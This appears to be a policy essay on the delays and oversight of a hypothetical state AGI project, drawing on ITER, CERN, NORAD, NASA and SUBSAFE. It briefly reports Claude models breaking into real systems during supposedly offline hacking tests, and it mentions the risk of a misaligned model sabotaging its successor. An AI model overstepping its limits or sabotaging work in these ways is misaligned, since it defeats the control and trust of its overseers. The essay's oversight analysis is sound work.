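International projects have the added problem of dividing the work among their members. In 2006 China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, which they hoped to switch on in 2016. Under the ITER Organization's 2024 plan, research will begin in 2034, and the reactor will first burn its intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039. The estimated cost has grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion.

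ITER's members make about 90 percent of their contributions in kind, as finished components, so that each country's industry gains experience. Each member therefore runs its own contracts, and the central organization must fit together parts from suppliers it does not pay. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel between them. The edges of the first Korean sections did not match the design closely enough for welding, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up assembly. SAGE's contractors had made the same kind of mistake with the cockpit data link, but they could fix it by redesigning one box.

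CERN, by contrast, collects most of its members' contributions in cash, in proportion to their national incomes, and it designs its machines and manages their construction itself. Its largest project, the Large Hadron Collider, was approved in 1994 and due to start in 2005. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about a fifth more than planned. The first beams circulated in September 2008, and nine days later a faulty electrical connection caused damage that took more than a year to repair. The collider still did what its designers promised. The project also had advantages, including an existing 27-kilometer tunnel and an organization with forty years of practice. Some countries did contribute parts, and in 2007 the supports of an American-built magnet failed a pressure test.

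The contrast favors the Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI, if its members pay in cash and let the institution decide. Forethought's plan to hire companies would also avoid ITER's division of labor, though its rule that half the computing power must be outside the United States could lead to some of it. Data centers are easier to divide up than reactor parts because they can be near copies of each other. But CERN's three-year delay is also a warning. It did physicists little harm because nobody was building a rival collider, but in AI at current growth rates, the same delay would leave a fixed design 125 times behind.

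### Where an AGI project would differ

An AGI project could start from models that hundreds of millions of people already use, whereas the FAA and the Air Force signed contracts for systems that nobody had seen work. This removes much of the risk that the product will not work at all. It does little to reduce the risk that the project will be slower than its competitors, and existing models offer less help with whatever is still missing.

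The government could also contract with the labs or absorb them. SAGE had to train hundreds of beginners, and the FAA had three positions to monitor IBM's software, but an AGI project could take over experienced teams with their tools. However, a merger would interrupt the work it was meant to speed up. Researchers would wait for clearances, some would refuse to move to a secure site, and teams with different methods would have to agree on one. If that took a year, the delay would roughly cancel out the gain from pooling the chips.

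A model is trained rather than written by hand, so the repeated revision of requirements that ruined AAS would not happen in the same form. A failed run wastes months of computing time, though engineers can often restart it from a saved copy. But the model depends on a great deal of ordinary software, which moves data, coordinates the chips, runs the tests and keeps out intruders. These parts depend on one another in the way that Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame for extreme overruns, and new security rules would change them most.

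Finally, AI now writes much of the software at the frontier labs, an advantage no earlier program had. How much time this saves depends on which tasks take the most time. In Benington's account of SAGE, coding took 10 of 130 man-years, so a machine that wrote all the code would have saved about 8 percent of the labor. If it had also done all the testing he counted, it would have saved 46 percent. The remaining 70 man-years went into deciding what the program should do. AI can help with that too, but it cannot settle a disagreement between the air force and its contractors, or between the Department of Energy and a lab.

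These differences make the software cases a poor guide to the core of the project, which is training a larger model by a known method. The cases are still a fair guide to the work a government would add, such as security, integration, approvals and contracts. Most of a state-led project's delay would therefore probably come from government involvement, and private labs would not face that delay.

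### Whether delay would make AGI safer

Delays in an inefficient government project would leave more time for research on control and alignment only if they slowed frontier AI development as a whole. Some people who worry about AGI might welcome that. It could happen if the government had merged the labs and led by a wide margin, but not if private labs or other countries continued at full speed. Safety researchers could then use the extra time, provided they had models to study and enough computing power.

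Construction delays are the most useful kind for safety research, because researchers can keep working with existing models while a power plant is late. If software or training is late, the project is likely to move them onto the repairs, as Raytheon did when its defects piled up.

The other danger is that managers may try to make up lost time by rushing the tests, which come last. Li reported in 1993 that the FAA had committed most of the money for 33 airport radars before it finished testing them, and that software problems had kept every one of them out of use. The Space Force planned to overlap the remaining tests of OCX when the program's schedule ran out. Both decisions were tempting, but neither saved time. An AGI project whose lead had shrunk to a few months would be under much more pressure, and staff who wanted to report a problem would feel it too.

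A late project might also make a larger jump. Suppose it falls two years behind its plan while chips keep arriving, and its leaders then try to catch up in a single training run. At fivefold annual growth, that model would use 25 times the computation of the one in the plan. A merged project would have no smaller models from those two years to learn from, so its testers would have less experience of how such a system behaves than if the project had stayed on schedule. The delay would help safety only if the leaders used it to build and test the models in between, which would take more time.

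## Who would oversee a state AGI project

The managers of a late project are tempted to rush its tests, so someone outside the project has to be able to find out and object. In the earlier programs, outsiders usually found out early but had much less success getting anyone to act.

### How bad news travelled

| Program | Warning | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAS | GAO, June 1985: the FAA would commit itself before testing the system | The FAA broke up the program in June 1994 | 9 years |
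| SDI | Parnas, June 1985: nobody could justifiably trust the software | The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress its verdict in 1988 | About 3 years |
| Patriot | Israeli data, February 11, 1991: the search area drifts | Corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26 | 15 days, one too many |
| OCX | Independent team, February 2012: Block 1 will be 24 months late | The Air Force declared a critical cost breach in June 2016 | Over 4 years |
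| BNATCS | GAO, September 2026: no master schedule | Duffy promised one on December 2 | 11 weeks, for a promise |

Most of these warnings were specific and correct, but the people who gave them had no power over the programs. GAO can read an agency's records, question its staff and publish its findings, but it cannot order an agency to stop a program. Congress can stop a program by withholding money, but it withheld only about a tenth of what the administration requested for AAS.

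Reports to senior officials also understated problems. In both 2012 and 2015, the official forecast of OCX's delay was about half what the analysts had expected, and even the analysts were too optimistic. The Nunn-McCurdy Act finally forced an admission because it is triggered by measured cost growth, not by a manager's opinion of how the program is going.

Polaris seems to support the opposite view, that a program does best when outsiders leave it alone, but its flight tests made missile failures impossible to hide. Raborn's office reported directly to the Navy's leaders and used its PERT charts partly to keep auditors away. The warhead's arming mechanism had no comparable flight test, and Livermore's physicists did not describe its fault to Congress until 1987.

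The FAA lost control of IBM's work despite having many auditors, because most of them checked the spending while three people monitored the software. SAGE's project office could not have relied on its contractors' schedules, since some groups hid their delays behind a larger delay. Overseers of an AGI project would therefore need engineers who can examine the models and talk to the people who train them. They would need such engineers more than the Navy did, because the most important question about an advanced model is how it behaves when the stakes are real, and that is more like the performance of the Navy's untested warhead than that of its missile.

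### What secrecy changes

A state AGI project would almost certainly be at least partly classified, but Congress would still have a role. The Defense Department puts its most sensitive work in special access programs, which exclude anyone not on an approved list, whatever their clearance. The law requires the secretary of defense to report on these programs every year to the armed services and appropriations committees, and to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. For the most sensitive of these programs, the secretary can waive the normal report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Those few legislators cannot discuss what they learn with most of their colleagues, and they may have no cleared staff who understand the technology.

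GAO's access would depend on which agency owned the project. GAO has staff with high clearances, and it regularly audits the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work and some classified defense programs, putting the sensitive details in classified reports. Intelligence agencies give it much less access. The CIA has resisted GAO audits since the 1960s, and under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, agencies are generally to cooperate but to withhold information on their core intelligence work and its funding. The secretary of defense can also block an audit by the Pentagon's own inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. Auditors would therefore have much better access to a project under the Energy Department, Harris and Harris's choice, than to one under an intelligence agency.

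Outsiders know little about cost control in classified programs, because they hear mainly about the programs that officials chose to reveal or could no longer hide. Lockheed's F-117 stealth fighter went from contract to operational service in about five years, entirely in secret. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reassured Congress about another secret program, the Navy's A-12 stealth attack plane. Within weeks, the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the first-flight date and exceed the contract's price ceiling by more than they could absorb. A Navy inquiry found that a cost analyst had already forecast a large overrun and that the program's managers had relied on more optimistic figures. Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had paid the contractors about $2.7 billion and received no airplane. Secrecy left very few people able to question the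 figures, though it did not cause the overrun.

The Manhattan Project is the extreme case. Its money came at first from the president's emergency funds and Army construction accounts. By early 1944 it needed so much money that the War Department had to ask Congress, so War Secretary Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders, and a few senators that June, what the money was for. The rest of Congress voted for the funding without knowing its purpose. Harry Truman, whose Senate committee investigated waste in war production, asked about the plutonium plant in Washington State in 1943 but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He got a full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, about two weeks after he became president.

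In December 1942, the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders expected it to cost about $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, and hardly anyone outside the project could question the increase. There was little objection afterward because the bomb worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, is said to have warned his staff that if it failed they would spend the rest of their lives testifying to Congress. Accountability after the event is tolerable when the risk is that a weapon might not go off, but it would be much less useful if an AI system escaped its operators' control.

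There are legitimate reasons to keep an AGI project secret. Details of how a lab trains its models would help every competitor, including China, and a published test for dangerous hacking skills would show attackers what to aim for. AI labs withhold such details too. These risks justify limiting how many people know, but they are a much weaker reason to exclude overseers. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and a few dozen cleared auditors would have added almost nothing to the risk of leaks. The Soviet Union learned the bomb's design from physicists inside Los Alamos, at a time when most of Congress had not heard of the laboratory.

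### Outside evaluators at the labs

Private labs have no general duty to let auditors in, but some have begun to do so. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the company's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

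On October 15 Anthropic went further. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a six-member METR team now has "employee-like access", with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

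METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redaction still matters. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could see METR's conclusions but could not check most of the reasoning behind them.

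OpenAI announced its own program in November, with four organizations as "embedded assessors". According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their overseers, will spend four months at OpenAI. The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides what they may see and can request redactions. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused.

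Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen access over time.

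A more serious limit is that Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control arise during internal use, often long before a release, when a misaligned model might sabotage its successor. A secret state project would use nearly all of its models only internally.

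There is some evidence that outside scrutiny works even before the outsiders start reading. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. The company then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

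Critics doubt that any of this amounts to a check. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. This objection is fair, though METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that the ties have not silenced it.

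Even an independent auditor would need a standard to audit against, and Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can debate it and develop standards, because otherwise everyone has to trust private judgments. A classified project would make this harder than any lab does now, because only a few cleared people would see its evidence, and they might never hear a good objection.

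### The government's own framework

The federal government has tested some frontier models before release since 2024, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 it began building a broader system. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could access a model up to 30 days before release, and it made the tests of hacking ability classified.

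The voluntary part soon looked doubtful. Ten days later the government ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic withdrew the models until July 1. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

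In August officials told the companies they would not publish the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Semafor reported that firms outside the process worried they could not judge whether to join. The administration had also told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its model reviews while it carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. In October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

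The government can easily defend classifying the hacking tests, but not hiding the rules. A critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) made the same distinction: "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now decides which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public.

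### Who can publish, redact and stop

| Arrangement | What the overseers see | What they can publish | Who can redact | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About what the company's risk assessors see | Findings, with no company veto | Anthropic, in set categories | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models and tests that OpenAI selects | Findings on released models only | OpenAI | OpenAI |
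| Federal framework | Models up to 30 days before release | Nothing at present | The government | The developer; the government can restrict releases |
| GAO on an unclassified program | Agency records and staff | A full report, minus sensitive details | The agency can mark details as sensitive | The agency, or Congress by withholding money |
| A classified state AGI project | What the department shows cleared legislators and auditors | At most a summary | The project's own department | The president, or Congress by withholding money |

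A state project would formally have stronger overseers than a company does, because Congress and GAO have their powers by law and the project's managers could not cancel them the way a company can end a contract with METR. But classification weakens those powers, while METR can at least publish a disagreement. A state project that took over Anthropic's work could also lose the existing outside check, since nothing would oblige the government to renew the company's agreement with METR.

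The table also shows that the federal government is the only outside body that can now hold back a lab's model. If it became the developer, Congress would be the only body outside the project with that power. The "no-year" money that Harris and Harris want would weaken Congress's power, because the project could keep spending during a budget standoff or while a committee withheld the next year's funding until it got answers.

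### Separating the roles

A government that built AGI would be its developer, its first customer and the regulator of everyone else's models. It could excuse its own system from tests it imposed on private rivals, or use the tests to slow the rivals down. Protect Democracy accuses the current administration of already using regulatory power to play companies off against one another. The FAA has a milder version of this conflict of interest, since it buys and runs the air traffic control system and also regulates its safety.

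The US Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons from 1946 and later both promoted and licensed civilian reactors. Critics said it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Chessen and Martell count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, yet the industry lost the public's trust. They blame fear of radiation and the industry's association with weapons, and expect a secret, centralized AGI project to arouse similar suspicion.

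A separate agency for AI could have the power to inspect work and to stop it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants and can order a plant to close. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. Training computation is currently growing fivefold a year, so in a race a 30-day stop would put a project behind by a factor of about 1.14, and a three-month stop by about 1.5. A project with a lead of a year or more would still be ahead after either, but a few stops in a row would use up a short lead. Cotra's objection also applies here, because an inspector would have to justify a stop without settled standards. The president, who would want the project finished, would probably appoint the agency's head.

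The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has reviewed safety at the Energy Department's weapons plants since 1988, is a weaker form of oversight that already operates inside a secret program. It cannot give orders, but it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. Its history shows that some public oversight of classified work is possible, but that the department under review may try to limit it. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting what the board could see, and Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right of access.

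International inspection would be harder. Gibbons notes that the comparison with nuclear weapons has led some people to propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Inspectors might similarly count chips and check how long they ran without seeing a model. But this would not show whether the model was safe, and an inspector with enough access to judge its safety could also learn how to copy it. New START's inspections also stopped in 2020 and never resumed, so even a working system depends on both governments wanting it.

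Countries that jointly owned a project would have trouble agreeing on who should audit it. In 2014, GAO reported that the estimated cost of the American share of ITER had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006 and that its completion date had slipped by 20 years. But the American schedule depended on the international one, which GAO judged unreliable and could do nothing about. The European Court of Auditors likewise checks Europe's share. No national auditor is responsible for how the parts fit together, which is where the problems with ITER's vessel arose.

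If a CERN for AI were an EU Joint Undertaking, the European Court of Auditors would audit the whole institution, though partners such as Canada would have to rely on an auditor that answers to the EU. In Forethought's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. If those included hiring the auditor, the other eight founders would have to trust an auditor chosen by the United States, the majority owner. Secrecy would make oversight harder. Governments that share secrets usually forbid the recipient to pass them on without permission, so a Dutch auditor might need US consent to read a file. The founders could use the treaty to create a joint audit team with clearance from every member and access to every site. They would have to do this before the project began, while the smaller members could still refuse to sign.

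## Safety culture under a deadline

An outside overseer can act only on what people inside a project notice and report. Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people report hazards and whether those reports can stop work. Deadlines strain these habits because stopping work delays the project. NASA's shuttle program and the US Navy's nuclear submarine program were both state-run and had schedules to keep, but NASA lost two shuttles after engineers had raised concerns, while the Navy has run nuclear submarines for decades with a far better record.

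### The false alarms at NORAD

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that SAGE served, also warned of missile attacks. Its computers under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado combined data from satellites and radars. They sent the results to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive reports that eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Soviet missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. Commanders canceled the alert because the satellites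 and radars themselves showed no missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

The next alarm came from a safety measure. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a dummy message to prove the lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's staff said they had no sign of an attack, but they also had no display of what their own computers were sending.

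Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how staff at the command posts realized within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors, some of which reported directly to every post, had detected nothing. The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed from post to post.

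Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Seven months after test data caused the first alarm, NORAD was still testing on the live system. It opened a separate $16 million test facility that September. It also changed the format of the dummy message and installed a display of outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

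Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the machine's error before anyone took an irreversible step. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The operators did well, but they were lucky that the false data looked so implausible. The senators doubted whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began amid such confusion. NORAD's staff thought that faulty equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980, so NORAD could not tell whether such faults were becoming more common.

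### The computer upgrade behind the alarms

The computers came from an upgrade that was a troubled software project. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the upgrade began in 1968, that its first operational date slipped from 1976 to November 1981, and that it ran $80 million to $100 million over cost. Eight contractors answered to four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made NORAD use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed for real-time work. NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements and spent almost a quarter of its software resources making the standard programs fast enough. GAO found that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first false alarm.

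GAO nevertheless blamed the false alarms on careless procedures and a lack of checks on outgoing messages, and found no link to the rules for buying computers. Hart and Goldwater thought those rules guaranteed obsolete equipment and wanted an exemption for missile warning. Representative Jack Brooks, who had requested GAO's review, had an interest in its conclusions because the purchasing law was known as the Brooks Act. GAO's explanation of the alarms is still convincing, because checking outgoing messages against the incoming data would have caught the faulty chip on any computer. The delays may have contributed indirectly, since programmers struggling to make a system fast enough have less time to write such checks. In 1985 GAO found that false warnings were still occurring.

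### How NASA got used to damage

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers had found O-rings from earlier flights partly eroded by the gas, which the design did not allow. They made small repairs, judged the remaining damage tolerable, and cleared the next flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as a gradual process in which departures from safety rules become routine in an organization.

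Each safe return seemed to confirm the engineers' judgment, but *Challenger* was lost on only the program's 25th flight. If every flight had a 12 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 straight successes would be 0.88²⁴, or about 5 percent, so those successes could rule out only a very high risk.

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, recommended a delay because the forecast temperature was lower than at any earlier launch and cold might stiffen the seals. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs that night's telephone conference of 34 people. A NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, voted without their engineers, and reversed the recommendation. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had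 something to add, nobody spoke. Engineers who still objected later testified that their managers' authority had intimidated them and that they had lacked the data to argue further. NASA had asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, although it normally required proof that a launch was safe.

In January 2003, insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after launch. Foam had fallen off on most earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. Engineers asked for the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers canceled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They also told the team assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but the team needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. On February 1, hot gas got into the damaged wing as *Columbia* reentered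 the atmosphere, and seven more astronauts died.

NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and its headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the board that the date had caused no undue pressure, but workers said it had, and the board believed the workers. After a large piece of foam damaged a booster in October 2002, managers let the next shuttle fly without a fix, then postponed the fix until after *Columbia*'s flight.

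Vaughan thinks deadlines explain only part of this. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves, and people played down test results they did not want. A later deadline alone would not have fixed either problem. Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation. But the board also had its own interviews and documents.

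NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the board found that safety staff got much of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. GAO had criticized this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not changed it.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Researchers disagree about how far good management can prevent accidents with dangerous technologies. High-reliability theory holds that a well-run organization can operate a hazardous technology almost without accidents. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the theory's main recommendations, including backup channels, authority for the people closest to a hazard, constant training and study of near misses. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems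 whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little time to intervene. Backups may even add to the danger by making the system more complex.

The alarms of June 1980 support both theories. Independent backup sensor feeds exposed the false warning, but the warning had reached the command posts through a dummy message that was itself a safety measure.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses in what should have been a favorable case for the optimists, since the military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California put nuclear warheads on some of their missiles,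 then launched another missile in a previously scheduled test. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

In a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concluded that the military had done better than anyone could reasonably have expected, but that the problems reflected "the inherent limits of organizational safety". He wrote before the government had declassified important records of the NORAD alarms, as *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that the absence of a nuclear detonation in a populated area since 1945 is poor evidence that none will happen. The shuttle program's managers made much the same mistake when they took successful flights as evidence that later ones would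 be safe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used both theories. It wanted NASA to act as though accidents were preventable, because managers who think accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could have removed. It also warned against blind faith in backup systems.

### Submarines and reactors

On April 10, 1963, the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but the Navy's best explanation begins with a pipe joint that failed and flooded the engine room. *Thresher* had about 3,000 such joints. During its last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on the condition that the testing did not delay the ship. About 14 percent of those were substandard, which implies more than 400 substandard joints on board. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan gave this account to Congress after the *Columbia*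 accident (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it created the SUBSAFE program. Submarines had to stay within limits until the Navy had certified them again, but they could still go to sea. SUBSAFE certification works as follows:

1. The contract for building or overhauling a submarine includes the SUBSAFE requirements. They cover only the parts that keep water out and bring the submarine back to the surface.
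2. Workers sign a record of each critical weld, part and test. If a record is missing, the Navy does not certify the work, however good it is.
3. The shipyard states in writing that it has met the requirements. A government office assigned to the yard checks the work and makes its own statement.
4. Auditors examine a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
5. The program manager presents the evidence to a senior official, in the presence of the technical authority and the safety office. Any of the participants can halt the process until someone has resolved a problem.
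6. After sea trials, a second review decides whether the submarine can operate without restrictions.

The fifth step depends on a separation of powers inside the Navy. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule but cannot waive a safety requirement. Only the technical authority, a group of engineers formally responsible for the requirements, can approve an exception. The safety office runs the audits and reports to neither the program manager nor the technical authority. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle program controlled the schedule, the engineering and the waivers.

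Sullivan testified that accidents outside combat had sunk 16 American submarines between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. From then until 2003, the Navy lost only *Scorpion*, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. This comparison slightly overstates the program's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Between 1945 and the loss of *Thresher*, the Navy had lost only two submarines, one after a fire and one in a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE covers. The later record is still good. In 2005 the *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed, and one sailor died, but its emergency ballast system brought it to the surface.

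The program has had failures too. In 1985 the Navy made the safety office independent, and the office's audits found lapses. A group of senior reviewers then found that staff were becoming complacent and beginning to treat standards as goals. To remind staff of the danger, the Navy plays a recording of a collapsing hull in annual training. The program's signed records are also reliable only if the people signing them are honest. A metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about three decades, until 2017.

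Hyman Rickover began the Naval Reactors program, which designs and supervises the Navy's nuclear power plants, in 1948. Its first submarine, *Nautilus*, was under way on nuclear power in January 1955, and by 2003 the program had more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. An urgent and largely secret military program can therefore be careful. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this safety record partly to the program's treatment of dissent. If nobody offers a minority opinion, managers have to make the critical case themselves. The director serves at least eight years, long enough to live with the results of a bad decision, and the program records the reason for every technical requirement. Even so, in 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water and falsified the logs.

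Copying good practice can take a long time. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) shows that the agency began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, five months before *Columbia*'s last flight. The Navy also had an easier task than an AI project would, because it builds similar submarines for decades and its engineers understand water pressure well enough to write requirements. Nobody can yet write comparable requirements for a model more capable than its developers.

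### The labs and a government project

The frontier labs have adopted parts of this system. The largest have written policies on which tests a model must pass before release. Some have given access to outside evaluators, and Anthropic published its account of models that broke into real systems during tests meant to be offline, an error similar to NORAD's. But at each lab, the leaders responsible for the schedule can also change the safety policy. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promises to announce the change and to keep the overall risk from rising meaningfully.

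The record on reporting safety concerns at AI labs is mixed. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, journalists revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticized the company, and OpenAI dropped the rule. In 2025 California passed a law protecting some lab employees who report catastrophic risks. So far, publicity and the ability of unhappy researchers to find work elsewhere have been important safeguards.

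A government project would have no investors waiting for revenue, and it could hold back a finished model without going bankrupt. It could also give a technical authority legal powers that no lab's safety team has. Naval Reactors is good evidence that this is possible. NASA is evidence against relying on government control to protect safety, because the shuttle program faced pressure from the White House and Congress even though no commercial rival could have put it out of business.

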